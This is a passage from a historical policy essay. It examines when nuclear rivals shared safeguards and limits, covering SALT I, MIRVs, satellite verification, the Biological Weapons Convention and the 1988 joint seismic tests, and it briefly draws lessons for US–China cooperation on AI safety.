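| China | 1982 and the 1990s | Overwhelming, and China was not trying to match it | Washington refused |
| Pakistan | After 2001 | Overwhelming | Washington gave other equipment and training instead |

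The American lead over China in the 1990s was about as close to settled as any in the nuclear age. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and China 45. In 1994 the United States had nearly 11,000 warheads, while China had a few hundred and its policy was to keep its arsenal small. China was modernising, and tested a new warhead design during the week of Hecker's visit to Mianyang, but it was not trying to catch up in numbers.

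On the lead-first view, a state with a large lead can safely give away a safeguard. The United States probably could have done so, but its lead did not make it more willing. Hecker suggests one reason. He writes that American and Russian weapons scientists worked together as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn". When one side knows far more than the other, nearly all the knowledge flows one way, and the leading state's public can easily see cooperation as a giveaway. A large lead may therefore make complex safeguards harder to share.

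A lead-first supporter can fairly object that the Soviet case involved very little. The Americans gave Moscow only an idea, which was about as small a concession as a hotline. China received the same idea because McNaughton's speech was public, so in 1982 it presumably wanted more than a description. On this reading, Washington treated the two rivals alike, sharing the simple part but not the complex part. I think this is the best objection to using the two cases as a test, and it is consistent with Ding's view that complexity matters more than the ranking.

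The Soviet date is also open to some argument. By the end of 1962, American officials knew that the missile gap had been a myth, so they may have felt secure enough to share the locks. But the American lead was not settled, because the Soviet Union was building missiles as fast as it could. The Cuban crisis had also just shown both governments how a war might start by mistake.

Spying and domestic politics clearly shaped what happened with China in 1999. They do not explain everything, because the Department of Energy had turned down the first request 17 years earlier and the Clinton administration had turned down another before the Cox committee existed. The fear of spying was also tied to the lead, because the United States had run a thousand more nuclear tests than China and so had a great deal to lose from theft.

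The danger each arsenal posed is another possible explanation. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, and an unauthorised launch of even a few could have started a nuclear war with the United States. China's much smaller arsenal gave Washington less to fear, and so less reason to take risks to make it safer. If this explanation is correct, the mid-contest view is right about the motive for sharing, and the stage of the race matters only because it affects how dangerous the rival's weapons are.

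The timing within the Chinese case also counts against the gap as an explanation. Between 1998 and 2005, American and Chinese scientists worked together, stopped, and then partly resumed, while the American nuclear lead stayed enormous. Political relations changed much more than the nuclear balance did. Russia had carried out 715 tests and was also far ahead of China, yet its weapons laboratories began working with Chinese ones in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020. Its large lead did not keep it from sharing sensitive science, though Hecker found little sign that the laboratories discussed safety or security.

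These cases show that a leader with an overwhelming advantage may still refuse to share a safeguard, which is a problem for the advice to secure a lead first and share afterwards. They are not evidence that an open contest makes sharing easier, since in 1962 Washington shared with Moscow only what it could safely tell anyone. Two or three cases also cannot isolate the effect of the capability gap, because the technology, the danger and the politics differed too.

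### Simple and complex safeguards in AI

According to Hatz, Ding applies the same reasoning to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", which would presumably control who can use a powerful system and for what. The principle that a dangerous system should need authorisation is easy to share. But a lock that works on a rival's most advanced model would probably depend on how that model is built and where it runs, so helping to install it would be closer to the help China requested than to McNaughton's speech.

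Much technical safety work in AI is complex in this sense. Some of it is also dual-use, unlike a combination lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND gives the example of a test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, which a developer could also use to train the model to attack. Research into how models work internally, meant to show whether they are safe, has occasionally led to more efficient designs. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) favours cooperation with China but rejects the simple rule of competing on capabilities and sharing all safety work, because safety and capabilities are "deeply intertwined".

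RAND therefore recommends starting with topics that reveal little about the technology, such as how to manage risks and report incidents. The United States may have something to learn from China about incident reporting. When RAND published its advice in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing the idea. An exchange in which both sides learn is easier to defend at home than the one-way teaching that Hecker's critics saw in the nuclear programme.

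RAND also considers the argument that secrecy achieves little because skilled Chinese researchers will eventually discover most of the same techniques. It accepts that this is partly true but replies that even a few months could be an important advantage if progress speeds up. The same reasoning would apply to almost any complex safeguard in a close race, so rivals who accept it will share mainly simple safeguards until the race slows down.

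For complex safeguards, RAND advises building relationships between experts early, because cooperation may need them later. It attributes the success with Moscow partly to earlier contacts and the failure with China partly to a lack of them. Hecker's history only partly supports this explanation. American and Chinese weapons scientists did have little shared experience when China first asked about locks in 1982. But by 1999 they had been visiting each other's laboratories for about two decades, and the Cox Report still ended their work within months.

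## Agreements at nuclear parity, 1969 to 1975

Unlike China, the Soviet Union tried to match the American nuclear arsenal, and by the early 1970s the two countries had equal numbers of missiles and bombers able to reach each other. In those years they also made the largest group of safety agreements they had yet made. In September 1971 they agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents and to move the hotline to satellites. At a summit in Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to limit missiles and missile defences, and their governments also signed agreements on naval incidents, space, science, medicine and the environment.

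If both sides expected the new equality to last, these agreements suggest that rivals need stable relative positions to cooperate, but don't need one side to lead. If either side expected to pull ahead again, the agreements were made while the contest was still open.

### Launchers and warheads

The figures below cover strategic weapons, those meant to strike the other superpower's homeland, so the warhead totals are much lower than for whole stockpiles. A launcher is a missile silo, a submarine's missile tube or a bomber. The estimates come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

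| End of year | US launchers | Soviet launchers | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Warhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1,888 | 571 | 4,703 | 829 | 5.7 to 1 |
| 1967 | 2,268 | 1,155 | 5,330 | 1,349 | 4.0 to 1 |
| 1969 | 2,109 | 1,739 | 4,986 | 1,815 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1970 | 2,100 | 1,985 | 5,239 | 2,216 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 2,247 | 7,873 | 2,573 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 1974 | 2,106 | 2,423 | 9,587 | 2,795 | 3.4 to 1 |
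| 1975 | 2,106 | 2,467 | 10,090 | 3,217 | 3.1 to 1 |

The Soviet Union passed the United States in launchers during 1971 but stayed far behind in strategic warheads throughout this period. The American lead in warheads shrank until 1970 and then grew again, because the United States had begun to put several warheads on each missile. The lead was about 6,900 warheads in 1975, compared with 3,900 in 1965.

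The Soviet figures are rough. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, later revised some of the warhead totals by as much as 12 per cent, though the pattern stayed the same. They also estimate that the Soviet Union kept only 15 to 20 per cent of its missile submarines at sea, compared with 60 to 65 per cent for the United States, so American forces were readier as well as better armed.

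Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless thought the two countries were at parity when they signed the 1972 agreements, according to TIME's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. He had good reason, since by then either country could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are interceptors that shoot down incoming warheads. They can speed up an arms race. Suppose a state thinks it needs to be able to land 200 warheads to deter its rival. If the rival builds 1,000 interceptors that each stop one warhead, the state will want 1,200 warheads. Interceptors can also make a first strike more tempting, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after being struck.

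American leaders were at first reluctant to give up such defences. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a memorandum of May 1969 in which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, called an ABM ban "probably not in our interest". A ban would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike, and Kissinger feared that a president who knew this would be less resolute in a crisis. He wanted to keep the advantage that the United States still had.

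Congress was reluctant to pay for Safeguard, the administration's planned 12-site missile defence system. In August 1969 the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate over its first funding. In April 1970 American negotiators offered to let each side defend only its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. But the Soviet delegation liked the idea. The Soviets had already scaled back their defences around Moscow, and CIA analysts thought they had realised that a determined attack would overwhelm those defences.

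The treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972 allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. According to NTI, each site could have 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The treaty also restricted large radars and banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States chose one around a missile field in North Dakota, but Congress soon shut the American site down.

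### The limits on offensive missiles

Nixon and Brezhnev also signed the five-year *Interim Agreement* (1972). It froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers, including those under construction, and capped the number of launchers on submarines. The agreement and the ABM Treaty are together known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Federation of American Scientists has put the agreement's text online.

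| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without retiring older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed after retiring older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States led, or the number of warheads on each missile. Both sides could replace old missiles with better ones. The United States proposed a ban on mobile launchers but withdrew the proposal, saying instead that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The delegations did not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, although one article barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones.

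The unequal numbers were hard to defend in Washington. In May 1972 Marshall Wright, a State Department official, warned that only "the most sophisticated 5%" of Americans would accept the explanation that the Soviets had been building missiles and the United States had not. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand that any later treaty set U.S. limits no lower than Soviet ones. Congress cared about relative gains and judged them by the number of launchers because launchers were easy to compare.

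The administration privately thought the deal favoured the United States. In the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office argued that the United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and could not compete with the Soviets on numbers until 1978. Under the agreement, the office wrote, "we are stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own." The notes were written to persuade sceptics, so they may exaggerate the bargain, but the American programmes they list were real, including a new submarine, a new bomber and, most importantly, multiple warheads.

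### Why multiple warheads stayed out

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968 and deployed the first in 1970.

Missiles with multiple warheads make it more attractive to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys 500 silos and has none left, while its victim still has 500 missiles. If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Missiles hidden on submarines would still deter such an attack, but each government would worry more about its silos.

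Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned in 1969 that a treaty with gaps would merely redirect the arms race. Kieninger (2016) takes the title *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* from him. Some State Department officials supported a MIRV ban, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed it.

The United States proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with inspectors, while the Soviet Union proposed banning their production and deployment, without inspectors. Each proposal favored the side that made it, because the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. A ban on tests would have preserved the American lead, while a ban that allowed tests would have let Soviet engineers catch up. In 1961, Khrushchev had made a similar complaint about the nuclear test ban.

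Kissinger's office blamed the failure on Moscow's refusal of inspection. Kieninger's evidence suggests that Washington was at least as responsible. He argues that Nixon and Kissinger were counting on MIRVs to restore American superiority, and he quotes Nixon as saying in August 1971, "we are not gonna freeze ourselves." In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs too.

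He was right about the five years but wrong about what would follow. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in about 1974, and its larger missiles could carry more of them. By 1977 it had more warheads on intercontinental missiles than the United States. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) notes that some intelligence projections put the number of these Soviet warheads as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The Soviets had about 6,400 in 1985, and the United States kept its lead in total warheads, but fear of a Soviet first strike damaged support for arms control.

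After agreeing on the outline of a second treaty in 1974, Kissinger said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." Arms Control Wonk (2016) questions his candour, arguing that everyone involved had known what would happen. Either way, the leading side chose to use its temporary advantage rather than trade it away.

### How satellites replaced inspectors

The test ban negotiators had spent five years arguing about inspectors, whom the Soviet government regarded as spies. The 1972 agreements needed no inspectors because each side would check the other with its own "national technical means", which mostly meant photographic satellites.

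The first type of American satellite, CORONA, photographed large areas and showed objects the size of buildings, submarines and aircraft. From 1963 a second type, GAMBIT, took detailed pictures of selected places. Both dropped their film to Earth in capsules. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, by 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had built no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. They reasoned that they would have seen any new complex in CORONA's photographs.

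The agreements limited things that satellite cameras could count, such as missile silos, which are large and take many months to build, and submarines, which spend a long time in a shipyard. Neither side had to show the other how its weapons worked. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons, and they set up a joint commission to discuss suspicious activity.

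Satellites were much less useful for checking MIRVs. A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Negotiators considered banning tests in which one rocket released several objects in space, but American spy satellites also released several objects, the capsules that carried their film back to Earth. CORONA and GAMBIT each had two capsules, and their successor, HEXAGON, would have four. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, tried to write a definition that covered warheads but not film capsules, and reported in October 1969 that it could not.

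The secrecy of the satellites was also awkward, because Congress and the public had to believe that the government could detect cheating, but the government did not officially admit to photographing other countries from space until 1978. In 1969 the head of NASA suggested that the United States build an open satellite just for checking treaties, but the government rejected the idea. Some reconnaissance officers also worried that the negotiators expected too much from the satellites' cameras.

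Counting Soviet silos by satellite did not depend on parity. It could have been done almost as well in 1965, when the American lead was large. Satellites removed an obstacle that had helped to block earlier agreements, so better cameras account for part of the apparent effect of the changing nuclear balance.

### Ships, spacecraft and scientists

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 was the most clearly useful of the period's agreements that did not limit strategic weapons. American and Soviet ships had been following and harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions and not to aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met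 every year to discuss complaints, and kept meeting after relations worsened in 1979. They exchanged rules and reports of incidents, but no information about how their ships worked.

The science and technology accord of 24 May 1972 went further by setting up a joint commission to arrange research in fields such as energy, chemistry, agriculture, water resources and the use of computers in management. That October, scientific bodies from both blocs founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, to study problems that industrial countries shared, such as energy supply and pollution.

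The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes IIASA as a model for a joint AI safety institute. It argues that spying never became a major problem there because the institute did only non-secret research. This understates the problem, since the Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership in the early 1980s, partly because of concerns about Soviet spying. The institute survived, and a spy would have found little of value in its files because it published its research. But a government can withdraw from such a body for political reasons even if it is losing no secrets.

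Apollo–Soyuz was the most visible project. On 17 July 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, and their crews visited each other. The project had a safety purpose, because one country might rescue the other's crew if their docking equipment was compatible. Engineers from both countries designed a common docking mechanism and exchanged details about their spacecraft. The Soviets also had to discuss the accident that had killed three cosmonauts in 1971, about which they had told the public little.

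Critics in the United States said the Soviet Union gained more from these exchanges than the United States did. They argued that Apollo–Soyuz gave Soviet engineers a close look at American technology and management, and gave the Soviet government the prestige of an equal partner although it had never landed anyone on the Moon. They also said that Soviet visitors studied computing and engineering while American visitors more often studied history or literature. Their best-known example was a commercial sale of 164 machines for grinding tiny ball bearings, which the US government approved in 1972. Critics later said the machines helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. Others replied that the Soviets could have bought similar machines elsewhere.

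Apollo–Soyuz is probably the best example for the lead-first view in this period. President Kennedy proposed a joint expedition in September 1963, while the race to the Moon was still open, but nothing came of it. Serious planning for joint flight began only after Americans had landed in 1969. By then the United States had won the race and could share without risking its lead, and the Soviet Union had turned to space stations. However, very little military power depended on docking spacecraft.

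Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states pursue a common goal in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. SALT I was coordination, and Apollo–Soyuz was collaboration. The critics' complaint applies mainly to collaboration, because two states can each limit their own missiles and check the other's with their own satellites without having to teach each other anything.

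### The biological weapons ban

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. His advisers considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack. According to CISSM, the University of Maryland's security studies centre, the country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories to other uses.

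Britain proposed a treaty that would make the ban general. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971, and the two superpowers then settled the final wording. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. On paper it was the most ambitious agreement of the period, because it banned a whole class of weapon.

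The Soviet government then broke it on an enormous scale. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, says that a massive expansion was starting just as Moscow signed. *Biopreparat*, another of the federation's pages, describes the organisation behind much of the work. The government set it up in 1973, and it looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, with about forty research and production sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

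Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating as well. American intelligence had spread false stories about a continuing secret programme, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), a report on a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The two historians think this deception may have led the Soviet Union to greatly expand its anthrax production. If so, the treaty failed partly because neither side could check the other. Inspectors could have shown the Soviet government that the American factories had closed.

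The number of agreements rivals sign is a poor measure of their cooperation. Negotiators finished the Biological Weapons Convention quickly because it required so little. The United States had already given up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union could sign without giving up anything because there would be no inspections. SALT I took two and a half years and limited much less, but each side could see whether the other was complying.

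Even if one side had settled the lead before the convention was signed, laboratories would have been no easier to inspect, because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons. In 2001, when the United States was far ahead of every rival, the Bush administration rejected a draft inspection system for the convention that other countries had spent years negotiating. It did so partly to protect American biodefence work and company secrets. The convention still had some value, because most countries appear to have obeyed it and it gave Western governments a legal basis for pressing Moscow in the 1990s. It was mainly dangerous to anyone who treated a Soviet signature as proof that the Soviet weapons were gone.

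### Settled parity or an open contest?

The best evidence that parity mattered is the Soviet refusal of an earlier offer. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, when the United States had more than four times as many launchers as the Soviet Union. Moscow refused, objecting that a freeze would preserve the American advantage. In June 1967, when the American lead in launchers was still about two to one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also refused to limit missile defences. In 1972 the Soviet government accepted limits on both strategic missiles and missile defences. The balance was not the only thing that had changed, since Johnson's freeze would have involved inspectors and SALT I did not. But a state that is behind has an obvious reason to reject a freeze, and by 1972 that reason mostly no longer applied to the Soviet Union.

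It is less clear whether the parity was *settled*. By Cold War standards it was settled in one respect, because each side expected to keep the ability to destroy the other. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that this gave the two governments a common outlook, and that more nuclear power no longer brought a proportional gain in political strength.

The arms race was still undecided. The United States expected to gain from MIRVs, and the Soviet Union was developing its own. Even at the signing, each side called the agreement inadequate. The American delegation stated that the United States could be justified in leaving the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits within five years. The Soviet delegation said that its larger submarine allowance only partly made up for American bases abroad and the submarines of America's allies.

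Both readings are partly right, and each fits a different part of the bargain. The rivals agreed to limits where they saw little to gain from racing. The ABM Treaty protected the ability to retaliate, which neither side expected to take from the other. The Interim Agreement capped launchers, which the United States had stopped adding and the Soviet Union had already built in large numbers. Neither agreement limited MIRVs, where the two sides were still racing and the Americans, who thought they were winning, saw much to gain.

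These agreements count against the strict claim that limits on capability require a settled lead. A lead-first supporter can answer that the United States signed as a confident leader, with three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and better technology. American officials did cite that lead to defend SALT I at home, but they did not treat it as a reason to limit MIRVs, where restraint would have mattered most. The Soviet Union signed only after it had caught up in launchers, not because it had accepted second place.

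Stability did seem to help arms control, which had less support in Washington once Soviet MIRVs made the balance look less secure. At Vladivostok in November 1974 the two sides agreed on equal ceilings, including one of 1,320 land- and sea-based missiles with multiple warheads, but President Ford never sent a treaty to the Senate. President Carter signed one in 1979, but the Senate did not ratify it. The 1972 agreements had not limited MIRVs, and this helped to unsettle the balance on which later agreements depended.

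### China, Vietnam and trade

Both governments also had reasons for better relations that were unrelated to the number of missiles each side had. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 raised the prospect of the United States and China working together against Moscow. Nixon wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and Kieninger stresses that the United States could not afford a faster arms race while it was fighting. The Soviet Union wanted American grain, credit and technology.

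China probably explains some of the timing. Moscow had been slow to agree to a summit, and became keener after Nixon announced in July 1971 that he would go to Beijing. But the arms talks had begun in November 1969, and Burr writes that the momentum towards strict ABM limits was already irresistible by the middle of 1971. The two governments had announced in May 1971 that they would concentrate on a treaty limiting ABMs, two months before Moscow learned of Nixon's trip.

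Burr finds that Nixon's attempt to trade arms control for Soviet help in Vietnam fell short. On 8 May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using, but the summit still went ahead two weeks later. Both governments evidently wanted it badly, though their reason could have been arms control, trade or simply a success to show at home.

Soviet-American cooperation outlasted the two countries' trade agreement, which suggests that trade was not the main reason for cooperating. Moscow cancelled the agreement in January 1975 because Congress had tied trade benefits to the freedom of Soviet Jews to emigrate. The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement nevertheless stayed in force, the navies continued their annual meetings, and Apollo–Soyuz flew that July.

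These motives help explain why the two sides reached so many agreements in a single week, and why some covered medicine and the environment. They explain less about which weapons the two sides limited. A Soviet government that needed grain could have accepted a freeze while it was behind, and an American government that needed to save money could have stopped building MIRVs.

### What power transition theory predicted

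Power transition theory usually measures power by economic size, and the Soviet economy remained far smaller than the American one, so the theory implies little about nuclear parity. Kugler and Zagare's nuclear version predicts that danger rises as the challenger catches up and is greatest once the challenger is slightly ahead.

The Soviet Union caught up with the United States in launchers and then moved ahead without attacking. Relations between the two were better from 1971 to 1975 than at any other time since the Second World War. Kugler and Zagare can reply that their theory allows for mutual deterrence between equals, and that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States overall, since the United States had three times as many warheads. Both replies are fair, but they make the theory hard to refute with this case. Classical deterrence theory, under which two well-armed equals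 should be cautious, predicted the outcome more directly.

The one serious scare came in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when Brezhnev suggested he might send Soviet troops to the region and the United States put its forces on a higher nuclear alert. The crisis ended within days. Parity had not prevented a dangerous confrontation, but neither side behaved as if it saw equality in missiles as a chance to win a war.

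The theory may still be partly right, because a challenger satisfied with its recognition has less reason to fight. Soviet leaders had long wanted Washington to treat them as equals, and it did so publicly at the Moscow summit. If that recognition led to cooperation, though, the American government obtained it by accepting the loss of its lead in launchers rather than by securing a lead first.

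## From joint seismic tests to laboratory partnerships, 1986 to 2014

Détente ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States built up its forces, and in 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Yet in 1988 American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the main Soviet test site. The Soviet Union broke apart in December 1991, and later in the 1990s the United States helped pay to dismantle Soviet missile submarines.

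This period offers the closest comparison in the nuclear record between cooperation during a contest and after it ended, because the weapons and many of the people stayed the same. If safety cooperation depends on a settled lead, it should have been limited before 1991 and much more extensive afterwards.

### How large were the Soviet tests?

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the number to the Pentagon. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger raised the offer overnight because the secretary of defense would accept nothing below 150. The limit took effect only in 1976, and before then American laboratories tested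 new warheads at two to seven times the limit.

The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, although both governments said they were obeying it. Several senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. American seismologists had to work from stations outside the Soviet Union, using a formula based mainly on explosions in Nevada. Because the rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, a Soviet explosion looked larger than an equal American one.

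Under the formulas that seismologists later worked out for the two sites, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have looked like about 470 kilotons to someone who used the Nevada formula unchanged. Applying half the proper correction would still have given about 265 kilotons.

In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that its estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction, but they chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed these charges on a failure to account for geology. A study for Congress in 1988 also found that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit.

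Even with the right correction, a single estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than a one in 40 chance of being estimated as low as 150. It was just as likely to be estimated at more than 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on an error in its favor.

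### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The best way to reduce both errors was to put instruments inside the Soviet Union. The two governments had nearly done so in 1979, when the Soviets accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, but by then the United States had decided it could not supply the equipment because of the export controls it had imposed over Afghanistan.

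A private group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), succeeded seven years later. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three stations around each country's main test site, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). NRDC wanted to show that verification was no obstacle to a complete test ban. The project also suited Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, because he had stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and was pressing the United States to do the same.

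American researchers set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. On the same day, in the decision *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), the Soviet leadership instructed the foreign ministry to inform Washington of the government's support. Western governments had wanted monitoring posts on Soviet soil since the experts' conference of 1958, and an environmental group had now obtained some at an estimated first-year cost of $2.4 million.

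The scientists had no Soviet nuclear tests to record during Gorbachev's moratorium, so they studied how well the local rock carried seismic waves. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions near the test site for this purpose. The permanent stations had seismometers in boreholes about 90 metres deep, and NRDC expected them to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site.

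Nearby stations improved the estimates in two ways. They could record several kinds of wave, including some that are often too weak to read at long range. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, together they have an uncertainty factor of

*F* = *K*^(1/√*n*).

Three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of 2 therefore give a combined factor of about 1.5.

Nearby stations could also pick up high-frequency waves, which help expose a test muffled by an underground cavity. An American experiment in a salt cavity in Mississippi had cut the signal by a factor of about 70, far less than Latter's 300, and theory suggested a factor of only about 7 at high frequencies. According to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a talk from autumn 1988, a muffled 5-kiloton test would therefore look like an ordinary explosion of 70 tons at a distant station but one of 700 tons at a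 nearby station.

Soviet openness had limits. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and in June NRDC and the Academy agreed to move the three stations. By autumn 1988 they had four stations working in the Soviet Union, none in Kazakhstan.

The American government was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test site only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of an American measuring method. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official American stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House refused, even though it complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

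The mid-contest view is about governments, and only one of the two supported this project. The Soviet decision is still striking, because Khrushchev had feared that inspectors would discover his country's weakness. By 1986 the Soviet Union had a huge arsenal that American satellites had been counting for years, so it probably had less to hide.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted Soviet scientists to see a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable gets shorter, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Scientists estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

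The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But the engineers had to know exactly where the cable and the bomb were. At a depth of 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between them could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons.

CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because the country being checked had to let inspectors drill a hole beforehand. Van der Vink and Paine think this was part of its appeal to officials who wanted to keep testing, since years of work on CORRTEX would not bring a complete ban any closer. Paine worked for NRDC, which was campaigning for a ban, but he and van der Vink also quote a former Pentagon official who had opposed a ban and said much the same in 1988.

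In September 1987 the two governments agreed to start full negotiations on testing and to plan a joint experiment in which each side would measure one explosion at the other's test site. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of American participants, Don Eilers recalls flying to the Soviet site in January 1988 with 19 other Americans. They were the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet test site. Relations between the weapons laboratories had not been friendly, and another participant remembers an American bomb from the mid-1980s with "Eat neutrons Ivan" painted on its container.

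The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. The readings apparently showed a violation by the United States, which had chosen CORRTEX to detect Soviet violations. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, which American officials considered unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

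The State Department said the test was within the limit, and it was probably right. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the CORRTEX readings were 11 and 16 per cent too high, well within the method's stated error. The United States had refused to let similar errors excuse Soviet tests. It also declined to publish the yield of the explosion in Kazakhstan, although Moscow had reportedly agreed to its release.

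The two governments then wrote detailed rules for checking the 150-kiloton limit, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine give it less credit, arguing that ratification was delayed mainly by disagreement in Washington over whether to limit testing at all. The two accounts are compatible, because the experiment removed the official objection to the treaty without requiring either side to test less.

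The joint seismic tests were a trial of verification, the third step on the scale of cooperation, and they confirmed a limit that both sides were already observing. But they opened some of the most secret places in both countries. The partners were also close to equal. The Soviet stockpile peaked at no fewer than 40,000 warheads in about 1986, when the United States had about 23,000. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors check.

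In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had something like parity, with doubts about whether it would last, so the United States did not have a settled lead. A lead-first supporter can object that Gorbachev was already negotiating from weakness, because he knew the Soviet economy was falling behind. This probably made him keener to end the arms race, but neither government expected the Soviet Union to disappear within four years, and Soviet leaders worried that Reagan's planned missile shield would upset the nuclear balance.

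### The weapons laboratories begin to work together

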